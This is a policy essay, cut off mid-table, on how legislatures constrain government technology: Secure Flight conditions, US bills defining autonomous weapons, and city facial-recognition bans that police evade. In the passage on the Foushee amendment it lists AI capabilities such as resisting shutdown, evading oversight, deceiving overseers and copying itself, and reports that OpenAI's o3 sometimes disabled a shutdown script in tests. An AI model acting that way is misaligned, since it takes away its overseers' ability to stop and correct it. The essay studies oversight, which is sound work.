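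Spending on development also created pressure to approve Secure Flight. The conditions blocked deployment but not development, so TSA had received about $300 million for the program by May 2009, and each year of spending on a system makes it harder to block its launch.

TSA's changes to Secure Flight after the launch are a more serious problem for this kind of condition. In 2010, after a failed attack on a flight bound for the United States, TSA began using risk-based criteria to pick out passengers who might not be in the terrorist database. It later began scoring passengers on travel-related data to find low-risk ones for faster screening. By 2014, Secure Flight classified every passenger as high, low or unknown risk, which made it closer to CAPPS II than to the program GAO had reviewed.

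A condition on deployment requires a system to be tested only once, and software can change a great deal afterwards. GAO's duty to review the ten conditions ended once TSA had met them all. The ban on risk algorithms in the 2005 and 2006 acts covered only money from those acts and earlier ones, so it could apply to later spending only if Congress repeated it. By 2023 TSA was using at least ten lists and processes to select people for additional screening, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat*.

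### Reports on autonomous weapons

For autonomous weapons, Congress has settled for much less. Three recent defense authorization acts require the Pentagon to keep the defense committees informed about Directive 3000.09, its policy on such weapons, as Basumallik and colleagues describe:

- The fiscal 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive, with the reasons for it.
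- The fiscal 2025 act requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that the Pentagon has approved and deployed, including any that received a waiver from the directive's reviews.
- Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires written notice within 30 days of each waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long officials expect it to last.

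None of these duties requires the Pentagon to wait before acting. The homeland security department had to give three days' notice before announcing a grant, but the Pentagon can report a waiver up to 30 days after granting it. Since waivers are meant for urgent military needs, soldiers could well have used the weapon before the committees hear of the waiver.

Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to state a waiver's expected duration but not to tell the committees if it extends the waiver, and an old waiver might not appear in the yearly reports. Basumallik and colleagues propose that the Pentagon give notice of every extension and regular updates on waivers with no end date.

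The public sees very little of this. A waiver notice must be unclassified, though the Pentagon may add a classified annex, but it goes to the committees and isn't necessarily published. Basumallik and colleagues' July 2026 review of the duties mentions no waiver reported by the Pentagon. An outsider cannot tell from that whether there were no waivers or the notices just weren't published.

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. Any resulting change requires a congressional briefing, but the committees cannot use the briefing to block the change.

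The paperwork objection is much stronger here than in the Secure Flight case, because no money depends on what the reports contain and no outsider has to check them. Another part of the fiscal 2026 act carries the same risk. It orders the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI, which must meet at least once every three months and send Congress one report by January 31, 2027. The act gives the committee no dedicated staff or budget. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the committee could become a "box-checking exercise", and by the end of June they had found no public sign that the Pentagon had met the April deadline for creating it. They see more promise in individual members of Congress who keep asking for information, such as Senator Jim Banks, who in March requested a briefing on the committee within 60 days.

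Congress could strengthen the yearly reporting requirement for autonomous weapons without writing new rules on autonomy. The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 would restrict the travel money of the under secretary for research and engineering until the Pentagon delivers an independent report on space-based missile interceptors. That official also helps decide which autonomous weapons may go into development. Congress could restrict the same money until the yearly report on those weapons arrives. It could go further and withhold the money to field a weapon until GAO has reviewed its test results.

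### Germany's vote on each contract

In Germany, a parliamentary committee has the kind of vote that committees of Congress cannot have under *Chadha*. The defense ministry must submit arms contracts worth more than €25 million to the budget committee of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, before signing them. The committee can hold up one purchase without affecting the rest of the defense budget. It can also approve a purchase with conditions, as it did in 2022 for armed drones and in 2026 for loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target and then dive into it.

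The 2022 vote concerned weapons for the Heron TP, an Israeli drone that Germany leases. The governing parties had largely settled the political question in their 2021 coalition agreement, where they promised to allow armed drones under binding and transparent conditions and rejected lethal autonomous weapons that are completely removed from human control. That standard still allows a lot of autonomy. For example, a loitering munition that picks its own target is arguably not "completely" removed from human control if a soldier launched it and can still call it off.

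The governing parties normally hold a majority on the committee, so it is unlikely to refuse a purchase outright, and much of the bargaining takes place before the vote. The ministry still has reason to take the members' demands seriously, because it will soon need their approval for another contract. But the members vote on a purchase, usually before the weapon is in service. If a later software update lets an approved drone choose targets by itself, the ministry needs a new vote only if the update costs more than €25 million or the committee required one when it approved the purchase.

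## How funding and defense bills define forbidden autonomy

Drafters of funding and defense bills disagree about which weapons count as autonomous, so their bans cover different weapons. Most American texts start from the definition in Directive 3000.09 and change a few words, sometimes with large effects. Under one Senate bill from June 2026, the Pentagon would need an act of Congress to field a drone that picks its own target after losing contact with its operator, but that drone might not count as an autonomous weapon under another Senate bill from the same month.

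### The Pentagon's definitions

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, as the Congressional Research Service recounts, and revised it in January 2023. The directive sorts weapons by who picks the target:

- An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system also picks its own targets, but a person can step in and stop it before it does unacceptable damage.
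- A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to attack only single targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), which closely follows the directive's definitions, lists what a semi-autonomous weapon may do by itself: find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the missile in. The Army's target-recognition tool does less than that, and a weapon that uses it is semi-autonomous as long as a soldier decides which vehicle to hit.

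The definitions overlap because one depends on what a weapon can do and the other on what the military intends it to do. A drone that can choose targets, but that the Army intends to use only on targets a soldier has picked, arguably fits both. Gillibrand's bill reduces the overlap by excluding from the semi-autonomous category any weapon with a mode in which it is meant to work autonomously.

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* sets requirements for autonomous weapons, as Breaking Defense (2023) reported when the revised version came out, but forbids none of them. The main requirement is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The directive requires a new approval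 if the algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. Some defensive weapons are exempt from this review.

The directive does not say what "appropriate" means. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government said that no single level of judgment suits every situation, and that judgment need not mean manual control of the weapon. Outsiders cannot work out the meaning from past decisions either. In 2023 the Pentagon told DefenseScoop that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*).

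It is unclear whether the Pentagon met President Trump's early-September deadline for updating the directive. The yearly reviews he also ordered put the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the think tank CSIS. The bills below all predate the deadline, so their drafters worked from the 2023 text.

### Meaningful human control in a US bill and an EU fund

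Critics of the Pentagon's standard often prefer "meaningful human control", but that phrase needs a definition just as much. H.R. 2894, the 2023 bill on nuclear launches, defines it as human control of both the selection and engagement of targets and the time, location and manner of use. Suppose a commander sends a drone over one valley at noon with one type of warhead, and the drone chooses which truck to hit. The commander controls the time, location and manner of use, but the strike doesn't meet the definition because the drone selected the target.

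The first part is so strict that the qualifier hardly matters. The bill bars the use of autonomous weapons that are "not subject to meaningful human control", but when a weapon is selecting its own targets, humans by definition do not control the selection. The qualifier matters mainly for a weapon that could choose its own targets but is running in manual mode. This strictness causes few problems for nuclear launches, where the Pentagon had already promised to keep a human involved. If Congress copied the test into a bill on all weapons, the bill would forbid defensive guns that navies have used for decades.

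The European Union uses the same phrase in a much narrower ban, which is in force. The European Defence Fund has about €8 billion for 2021 through 2027 for joint defense research and development by companies from several countries. Under Article 10 of Regulation 2021/697, the fund cannot support lethal autonomous weapons that lack "the possibility for meaningful human control" over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against humans.

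The rule covers only strikes against humans, so the fund can still support weapons that attack missiles, drones or radar stations on their own. The regulation does not settle whether an attack on a tank with a crew inside is a strike against humans, although many of the hardest cases are of this kind. A weapon with a manual mode may also qualify for funding, because it offers the "possibility" of human control even if soldiers never switch that mode on. The regulation does not define meaningful human control, and it exempts early warning systems and defensive countermeasures.

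The exclusion is a funding rule and nothing more. A member state can develop the same weapon with its own money.

### Bills that rely on "appropriate" judgment

Two of the 2026 Senate texts turn the directive's standard into a prohibition. Senator Elissa Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (S. 4113), introduced in March, would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, or to monitor or target people in the United States without an individual legal basis. It would also forbid lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The bill adds "supervision" to the directive's phrase but defines neither term. Like H.R. 2894, it relies on a fixed version of the directive, and would require every other use of AI in autonomous weapons to follow the text of January 25, 2023.

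The waiver in the Guardrails Act is much more exact than the ban. The defense secretary could waive the ban on autonomous weapons for one system for up to a year and renew the waiver. The secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances require the waiver and that the system is no more likely than trained human operators to produce a result the commander did not intend. The comparison would have to use the operators' documented error rate for equivalent work under equivalent conditions.

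This is a real test, unlike "appropriate", but it has at least one flaw, which is that it compares error rates and ignores the total number of errors. Suppose gunners pick the wrong target 2 percent of the time and a drone swarm does so 1 percent of the time, so the swarm passes. If the gunners make 100 decisions a week and the swarm makes 10,000, the gunners make two mistakes and the swarm makes 100. The swarm's errors may also come in clusters, because every drone runs the same software, and if one mistakes a school bus for a target, the others will too. The test would also be hard to apply, because armies rarely have good records of how often soldiers err under fire.

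The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), is far more detailed. Section 1647 would write much of the directive into the U.S. Code. It would require senior review before development and before fielding, limit each approval to three years, and require the Pentagon to keep records that allow review after a strike. Besides the ban on nuclear launch decisions, it would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI or autonomy in lethal force by an autonomous weapon "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Bloomberg Law described these provisions as essentially a ban in *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026).

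The section on autonomous weapons defines "appropriate levels of human judgment" as two levels. Level 1 covers weapons that pose little or no risk to human life if they fail, and Level 2 covers weapons that pose moderate or high risk. These levels are based on danger and determine how much testing a weapon gets, but the definition doesn't specify how much human judgment a Level 2 weapon requires. The idea came from Senator Chris Coons, whose bill text also sorts weapons by "level of human judgment" (Office of Senator Coons, 2026).

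An amendment from Senator Mark Kelly added a second standard, "ultimate human responsibility" (Small Wars Journal, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, 2026). Under the Senate text, this means a commander or operator can understand the weapon's situation, keep its use lawful, and supervise, intervene in or stop its use of force. But the last condition applies only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could design a drone with no radio link and then argue that intervention isn't appropriate.

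Section 1647 also has an emergency clause, which states that nothing in the section may be read as preventing the rapid deployment of AI-based weapons in a national security crisis, a military conflict or a war. Those are the times when the Pentagon would most want to use them. The same clause describes the section as temporary until the technology matures, but does not specify when that would be or who decides.

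The bill was not law by October 2026. The committee had sent it to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9, and it reached the Senate's calendar on June 15. Kelly himself voted no because of its cost and the war with Iran. By October the full House had passed its own version. Both chambers must pass the same text before this Congress ends in early January, or the new Congress will have to start again. The House approach may differ a lot from the Senate's. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, a House subcommittee's text would have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI systems that support, recommend or influence decisions on the use of force.

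### Bills that list what a weapon may do

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (S. 4697), known as the HALO Act, changes parts of the directive's definition. Under the directive, an autonomous weapon must be able to select *and* engage targets, but under the HALO Act it need only be able to identify, select *or* engage them, so a weapon that only identifies targets would count. That would cover a very large number of sensors and sights, so the bill exempts many of them by excluding systems whose only purpose is to identify potential targets.

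The HALO Act also puts back the word "human" before "operator". The 2012 directive said "human operator", as a summary by the Federation of American Scientists shows, but the 2023 version says only "operator". The difference would matter mainly if the Pentagon ever argued that one piece of software can operate another.

The HALO Act sets out design rules and leaves less to judgment. Each weapon must attack only targets on a set list, within a set time and area, and must break off if it can't stay within those limits. A "designated commander" must have ultimate control over the use of force. The bill defines this person as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, who might be a general several hundred miles from it.

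The HALO Act's most exact rule concerns lost communications. A weapon on an unmanned platform would have to be built so that, if its link fails or degrades, it does not select and engage targets that an authorized human operator had not already selected. The 2012 directive had a similar rule, but only for semi-autonomous weapons. The HALO Act would extend it to autonomous ones. Jamming is often the whole reason to build in autonomy, because enemy jammers can cut a drone's link within minutes and a drone that can continue without it is much more useful to an army.

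Gillibrand's bill keeps the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon and would bar the Pentagon from developing, buying, fielding or using almost any weapon that meets it. The bill's main exception is for operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed base, ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. These weapons could fire only at military objects, not at individuals. Smaller exceptions cover non-lethal weapons, such as jammers, and weapons that intercept surface-to-air missiles. The defense secretary would have to certify that every excepted weapon had passed legal review and realistic testing, and send the certification to Congress 30 days before the weapon is fielded.

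For any other autonomous weapon, the defense secretary would have to ask Congress for a joint resolution that names the weapon and its mission. The authorization would expire after three years. Congress, rather than the Pentagon, would therefore decide which weapons are acceptable. Since both chambers would have to pass the resolution and the president would normally have to sign it, this process avoids the legal problem that *Chadha* raises for committee vetoes. But Congress is slow, and the Pentagon would have little chance of getting a new weapon approved during a war, even with the bill's special procedures for a quick vote.

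### A ban on capabilities

Representative Valerie Foushee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) for the House NDAA contains four funding bans. Two resemble those in other bills, one on surveillance and one on AI that would enable the autonomous use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other two define forbidden AI by what a system can do, regardless of how the Pentagon wants to use it.

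These two bans apply to "advanced" systems, meaning those trained with more than 10^23 computing operations or those that reach performance thresholds set by the defense secretary. One ban takes effect when the secretary determines that such a system poses an unacceptable risk to human control. The other needs no determination. It bars money for any advanced system that is designed to do certain things without human authorization, shows the capability to do them, or could do them after foreseeable use or modification:

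- resist shutdown, evade oversight or materially deceive the people in charge of it, whether or not it succeeds;
- substantially improve its own capabilities;
- copy itself, move to new computers, or acquire large amounts of money or computing power;
- break into critical infrastructure, or steal or destroy its data.

The computing threshold excludes very few current language models. A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model, from 2024, has 8 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 7 × 10^23 operations. That exceeds the threshold, although the model runs on a good laptop. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, also exceeds it, and the leading models of 2026 are all far above it. A small image-recognition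 program of the kind that might steer a missile would usually be below it.

Which models the amendment covers therefore depends entirely on its list of capabilities, and that list may exclude few of them. In tests that Palisade Research published in 2025, OpenAI's o3 model sometimes disabled the script meant to shut it down. A model that writes good software can probably write a program that copies its own files to another server, if someone gives it access. Read literally, the amendment could bar money for most of the leading models, including those on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. A narrower reading would cover only models that have done such things without being told to, but the words "could through reasonably foreseeable use or modification" make that reading hard to defend.

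Foushee's amendment would have the secretary certify each year that its bans still fit current risks and recommend changes. This yearly review is sensible because the amendment's threshold was already out of date when she wrote it. She submitted the amendment to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the floor, but it is unclear whether the House ever considered it.

### Five hard cases

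The differences are easier to see in particular weapons and programs:

- A crewed warship's close-in gun fires automatically at incoming missiles. A sailor can stop it.
- A loitering munition circles over a battlefield looking for one model of enemy missile launcher. Its operator is supposed to confirm the target, but jamming cuts the link, and the munition picks a launcher and attacks it.
- A program produces a list of targets. An officer approves each one in a few seconds, and pilots then bomb them.
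- A missile-defense battery protects an air base. In automatic mode it fires at incoming missiles, and its crew can stop it.
- A software agent built on a large language model works in a command center. It reads intelligence reports, chooses targets and sends fire orders to an artillery crew, and no officer checks each order.

The table applies each text to these cases. It treats H.R. 2894 as if Congress had extended the bill's test of human control from nuclear to conventional weapons.

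| Text | Ship's gun | Munition without a link | Target list | Missile battery | Software agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Allowed without senior review | Allowed after senior review | Not autonomous | Allowed without senior review | Unclear whether it is a weapon |
| H.R. 2894's test | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails, if it is a weapon |
| European Defence Fund | Eligible | Unclear | Eligible | Eligible | Probably eligible |
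| S. 4113 (Guardrails) | Allowed | Depends on "appropriate" | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear whether it is a weapon |
| S. 4784 (Senate NDAA) | Exempt from review | Arguably not autonomous | Needs review | Exempt from review | Needs review |
| S. 4697 (HALO) | Exempt against missiles | May not attack unless an operator had selected the target | Commander must analyze it, if it is part of a weapon | Exempt if used only against missiles and similar threats | Commander must control it, if it is part of a weapon |
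| S. 4656 (Gillibrand) | Allowed after certification | Banned unless Congress approves it | Allowed after senior approval | Allowed after certification | Allowed after senior approval |
| Foushee amendment | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on the model | Not covered | Probably barred |

The texts disagree most about the loitering munition because they differ on what it means to select a target. The munition's operator chose a model of launcher but no particular launcher. The HALO Act says that a model of tank or aircraft is not a "specific target group", so the munition counts as autonomous. The Senate NDAA text says that a weapon isn't autonomous merely because it uses "autonomous terminal guidance" to find a target *class* that a human designated before launch. The Pentagon could argue that this describes the munition. But the same section also has a much narrower exemption, for guidance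 toward a target that a human designated individually, which would be pointless if the looser definition already exempted guidance toward a whole class. The drafters seem to have combined two texts without noticing the conflict.

Even the HALO Act leaves some ambiguity here. Its lost-link rule forbids attacks on individual targets, groups, or "general classes or specific types of targets" that no operator had previously selected. This could let an operator select a whole class of targets before launch and the munition attack targets in that class after losing its link.

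Apart from H.R. 2894's test, the texts mostly agree on the two defensive systems, but their exceptions differ in some cases. The HALO Act exempts fast defenses only if nobody's death or serious injury is a foreseeable result. A battery that shoots only at missiles can meet that condition, but many batteries also shoot at aircraft. In 2003 American Patriot batteries in Iraq mistook a British and an American jet for missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. Gillibrand's exception requires people on board, so it would cover the gun on a destroyer but not the same gun on an uncrewed ship. The Senate NDAA text exempts both.

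None of the texts forbids the officer's quick approval of the target list, although this is probably the case closest to current practice. Small Wars Journal cites a *New Yorker* report that a user of Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, needed four clicks to get from identifying a target to destroying it. The test in all of the definitions is whether a human selects the target, and the officer does. The HALO Act comes closest to addressing the problem, with a provision that testing "may include" a check on whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and reject a recommendation. Because that check is optional, the table contains no binding rule on how carefully a person must decide.

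Most of these definitions also leave a gap for the software agent, because they begin with the words "a weapon system" and a program in a command center has no gun or warhead. CSIS therefore proposes treating the whole software chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The Senate NDAA text and Gillibrand's bill avoid the gap by also covering AI that supports lethal targeting. Foushee's amendment covers the agent because of the model it runs on.

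### Vague standards and exact ones

Critics of the directive's language say that a standard like "appropriate levels of human judgment" forbids nothing, because the department that wants the weapon also decides what is appropriate. The department can also count almost any human decision as that judgment, whether an engineer's in writing the targeting code, an official's in approving the design or a commander's in ordering the launch. Paul Lushenko, a lecturer at George Washington University, told Small Wars Journal that both "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" are open to interpretation, and that the argument for building checks into a weapon's design complicates matters further. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor at Caucasus International University in Tbilisi, said that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems."

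The objection is especially strong for a funding ban. An official breaks the Antideficiency Act by spending money that Congress has denied, so someone has to be able to identify that spending. An auditor can find out whether the Army paid for a munition that attacks without a link, but it is much harder to show that a particular strike involved too little judgment.

Defenders of flexible standards reply that exact ones become outdated or ban things the military needs, and these bills contain examples. Foushee's threshold was six years behind the technology. H.R. 2894's test would rule out a ship's last defense against a missile if Congress applied it generally. The HALO Act's exemption for fast defenses was surely meant to cover defense *against* drones, but it lists "unmanned aircraft systems" among the things exempted. That mistake, which a vague standard would have avoided, could free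 some attack drones from most of the bill. Tan (2026) takes a middle position in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, arguing for updating the Pentagon's definitions while keeping their basic structure.

The reply is right about the drafting errors, but they don't fully support its conclusion. Congress can fix a bad threshold or a missing "against", and it can give a rule an end date so that it has to reconsider the rule. A vague standard may never get that attention, because nobody can show when it failed. Flexible standards have some value when they come with a review process. The directive's reviews put senior officials' names on a decision, which may have stopped some bad ideas early. But the Pentagon does not publish the results, and the yearly revisions that keep the directive current could just as easily weaken it.

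A narrow rule about something testers can observe, with a short list of exempt defenses, is probably the better model for a law that has to bind a reluctant department. The HALO Act's lost-link rule would be a good candidate if its wording on target classes were cleaned up. Testers could check it by jamming the radio on a range and seeing what the weapon does.

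## Bans on buying surveillance and automated decision tools

More than a dozen American cities have banned their police from using facial recognition, and some bar city agencies from acquiring almost any surveillance tool without a public vote by elected officials. Police use these tools every day, so there is already evidence of how agencies comply with these laws or evade them, which doesn't yet exist for the autonomous weapons bills in Congress.

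A city can ban its police from acquiring facial recognition or from using it, the same choice Congress has with the Army's target-recognition tool. It can also ban police from using results that others obtain, so that an officer can't email a photo to the police in the next town and act on the name they send back. Police departments in several cities noticed that their city had left out this last ban.

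### San Francisco's ordinance

In 2019, San Francisco became the first major American city to adopt a ban. *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), an ordinance of the city's Board of Supervisors, defines surveillance technology as any software or device "used, designed, or primarily intended" to collect, retain, process or share information that can be associated with a person or group. It names license plate readers, body cameras, gunshot detectors and software that forecasts crime. Because the definition could also cover an office printer, the ordinance originally listed 15 exceptions, and now lists 17, including office equipment, business records and emergency dispatch systems.

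San Francisco's ordinance defines face recognition as an automated or semi-automated process that "assists in identifying or verifying an individual based on an individual's face". The word "assists" means the definition covers software that only shows an officer ten possible matches. This makes it much broader than most definitions of autonomous weapons, which don't cover a tool if a human makes the final choice.

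A department needs the board's approval before it buys most other surveillance tools. It writes a report on the tool's costs and its effects on civil liberties, and a policy that lists the permitted uses. The city's Committee on Information Technology considers both at a public hearing and makes a recommendation, and the board then votes. The city's purchasing office enforces this order, and the City of San Francisco's *OCA Technology Purchasing Guidebook* requires the policy to exist before anyone signs a contract.

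A department also needs approval to apply for a grant, accept a donation, borrow a tool, use an old tool for a new purpose, or arrange for an outsider to supply surveillance data regularly. The approval requirement therefore covers gifts, which a funding ban does not. In 2025 the board approved a $9.4 million donation of a police surveillance center, most of it from a foundation created by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, according to EFF's *San Francisco Gets An Invasive Billionaire-Bought Surveillance HQ* (2025).

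The rules for facial recognition are stricter. The 2019 text made it unlawful for a department to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or any information obtained from it, including other people's results. An officer who receives a match without asking for it does not violate the ban, as long as the department logs the match.

The ordinance has several exceptions:

- The district attorney and the sheriff, whose investigations a California city may not obstruct, can exempt a tool by certifying in writing that they need it.
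- Any department may use an unapproved tool in an emergency that involves imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must stop within seven days and report to the board within 60.
- Departments may go on using tools they had before the ordinance until the board votes on a policy for them.

### Searches run by somebody else

The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (January 2021) reported on 17 facial recognition bans, based on their texts and interviews with local officials. In six of the cities, officials said the police could still get facial recognition results from other agencies, private businesses or both. Pittsburgh's ordinance exempts technology that another government body operates. Ricky Burgess, a council member who voted for it under protest, told his colleagues, "This does not stop facial recognition."

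Northampton, Massachusetts, bars its police from spending any resources, including staff time, on facial recognition. The police chief told The Markup that officers could still use results from other agencies and businesses. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) disagreed, because the law has no exceptions. Marlow's reading fits the law's wording better, since an officer who follows up on a match is spending time on it. But the chief's reading applies until a court or the city rejects it.

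The question came up in San Francisco within about a year. In 2020 the police sent out a bulletin with a photo of a man suspected of firing a gun. The Northern California Regional Intelligence Center, a partnership of federal, state and local agencies, ran the photo through facial recognition software and sent back a name. The police claimed that several officers had already recognized the man. They told The Markup that the department would not be able to use such identifications in the future.

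The Washington Post reviewed police documents in 2024 and found that San Francisco officers had asked outside agencies for at least five facial recognition searches since the city's ban took effect. None produced a match. Officers in Austin, Texas, which has a similar ban, had made 13 requests to a neighboring department, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition*. Biometric Update's *San Francisco police hit with lawsuit over facial recognition use* reported that the San Francisco police later admitted to getting around the ban six times and blamed two officers for most of the violations.

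Six searches in about five years is very few for a large police department, so the ban probably deterred most officers. But the count includes only requests that left a written record. Chesa Boudin, a former San Francisco district attorney, told the Post that police "are using it but not saying they are using it".

Unlike most funding bans, San Francisco's ordinance lets anyone harmed by a violation sue if the city fails to fix it within 30 days of a written complaint, and it requires the city to pay their legal costs. In October 2020, protesters sued, alleging that police had watched that year's demonstrations live through a business district's camera network without the board's approval. Police had a remote link to more than 400 cameras, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *Williams v. City and County of San Francisco*. In July 2024, the nonprofit Secure Justice sued over the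 facial recognition searches and missing policies for other tools. The group claimed that police had broken the ban many times in four years, according to KALW's *A recent lawsuit claims SFPD is violating facial recognition bans* (2024).

The city's current code gives the police a possible defense. It bans information obtained from face recognition "on City-issued software or a City-issued product or device", so a search on another town's computers arguably falls outside the ban. The original ordinance did not contain those words. But the exception for unsolicited matches suggests that the ban does cover results from outside. The exception protects only departments that did not request the match, a condition that would serve little purpose if the ban never covered such results.

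### What San Francisco's auditors found

The most detailed evidence on compliance comes from *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office. The auditors checked the approval of one tool at each of 11 departments and the annual reports on one tool at each of 12. They chose the departments for convenience, so these results do not give citywide compliance rates. They also counted policies across the city.

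By August 2024 the city had approved 53 policies, but 31 tools that departments already had in 2019 still lacked one. Of these, 22 belonged to the police. Staff shortages and the pandemic explain some of the delay. The design of the ordinance probably explains more, because a department may keep using an old tool until the board votes on its policy. A department that never submits a policy faces no consequences unless somebody sues.

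All 12 yearly reports arrived on time, but some contained almost nothing. In its report on drones, the fire department wrote only that "The technology has been used according to policy." The police reported the number of gunshot detector alerts but not how many were real. San Jose classed 64 percent of its own detectors' alerts as real gunshots and 19 percent as false alarms in a report covering most of 2023.

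The police filed six reports on emergency uses. Two were late, one by 8 days and the other by 45. The auditors could review only the reports that departments had posted, because nobody in the city tracks emergency use. San Francisco had assigned one employee to administer the ordinance, while San Jose had four full-time employees and one part-time employee for privacy and AI.

The exemptions matter more than the late reports. The district attorney had exempted 26 tools and the sheriff 22, and both lists include facial recognition software. The auditors noted that a device for anonymously counting park visitors goes through the full process, while some of the riskiest tools are exempt. They recommended matching the level of review to the risk. The Board of Supervisors declined, saying the technology committee already did this in practice.

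### Places that loosened their bans

San Francisco's voters had already weakened the ordinance by then. In March 2024 they approved Proposition E, which aimed to reduce police paperwork. It lets the police acquire a new surveillance tool and use it for a year before they submit a policy, then continue unless the board votes to reject the policy. Previously, the police could not use a new tool without the board's approval. The measure also exempted public safety cameras and drones from the ordinance. As the auditors read the law, the police may now run facial recognition on video from drones that are chasing vehicles.

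In December 2024 the board itself reduced required reporting for all departments from every year to every two years. Under *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (2024), departments also no longer have to report what a tool costs each year or which outside agencies received its data. Dropping the requirement to report data recipients seems unwise in a city whose main compliance problem involves exchanges with other agencies. The amendment also added a public count every six months of the tools still waiting for a policy.

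New Orleans banned facial recognition and several other police tools in 2020, after the police admitted they had hidden their use of facial recognition from the city council for years, according to the privacy group EPIC (2022). In July 2022, during a surge in violent crime, the council voted 4-2 to let officers request facial recognition searches in violent crime cases, Police Magazine (2022) reported. Mayor LaToya Cantrell, who had asked for the change, called the technology a "force multiplying tool" in the City of New Orleans' *Mayor Cantrell Praises Passage of Facial Recognition Technology Ordinance* (2022). The council still prohibited using it as a "surveillance tool".

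The police soon went beyond the looser rule as well. Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer, Bryan Lagarde, collects video from over 5,000 cameras. Most are on private property, and the owners pay a yearly fee, according to Michigan Public (2025). In 2022 Lagarde added live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watch list and sends officers the location of any match. Reporters uncovered the arrangement with the police in May 2025, and Bolts, a magazine about local politics, describes it as informal.

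The department had supposedly paused the arrangement that spring. A council member proposed an ordinance to authorize live searches but withdrew it in August, citing a new state law on immigration enforcement and a need for further study (Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025)). *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026) describes emails showing that officers were still sending photos to Lagarde in November 2025. A researcher filed complaints against those officers. The department dismissed the complaints, saying that asking Project NOLA for a search was not a "use" of facial recognition.

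A ban on purchases would not have helped, because the department had no contract with Project NOLA. San Francisco's wording would have been much harder to avoid, because it requires approval for even an oral agreement to receive surveillance data regularly from an outsider. Under that wording, the city would not have had to prove that an officer "used" anything.

Virginia changed its law faster. In 2021 it barred local and campus police from buying or using facial recognition unless a statute expressly authorized it. The legislature authorized it in 2022, after supporters argued that the software had become more accurate and helped solve serious crimes. The new law lists permitted purposes and requires the software to score at least 98 percent in federal accuracy tests, with little variation between demographic groups. Live tracking of people in public remains illegal, and Biometric Update's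 *New Orleans debates real time facial recognition legislation* still includes Virginia among the states that forbid it. The 2021 ban stopped local police from using the technology for a year while legislators wrote the conditions.

### New York's purchase ban that never took effect

New York State tried to apply the same kinds of restrictions to software that makes decisions about people. The New York State Senate's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act* (2023), known as the LOADinG Act, became law in December 2024. Separate clauses barred state agencies from using and from buying automated decision systems without "continued and operational meaningful human review". Both clauses applied to decisions about public benefits and to anything else with a material effect on people's rights, safety or welfare. The reviewer had to understand the system's limits, be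 trained to use it and have the authority to change its decisions.

Neither clause took effect. New York's governors often sign a bill after privately agreeing with legislative leaders on a second bill that amends it. In this case, the second bill (New York State Senate, 2025) repealed both clauses in February 2025. In December 2025, another act (New York State Assembly, 2025) restored impact assessments and some human review, but not the ban on purchases. Two months later, an amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the restored requirements.

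*New York's LOADinG Act*, a critical history from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, notes that the sponsor's memo on the first repeal called some provisions unnecessarily burdensome, and that the negotiations left little public record. The remaining law mostly protects jobs. Until July 2028, state and local agencies may not use an "artificial intelligence system" to displace employees or take over their current duties. The state must also publish an inventory of its agencies' AI systems.

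The current definition covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions that could "directly impact the public", which includes meaningfully influencing who gets benefits. It excludes basic calculations, basic automation and software that follows preset rules. Suppose that a benefits agency uses three tools:

| Tool | Definition in the 2024 act | Current definition |
|---|---|---|
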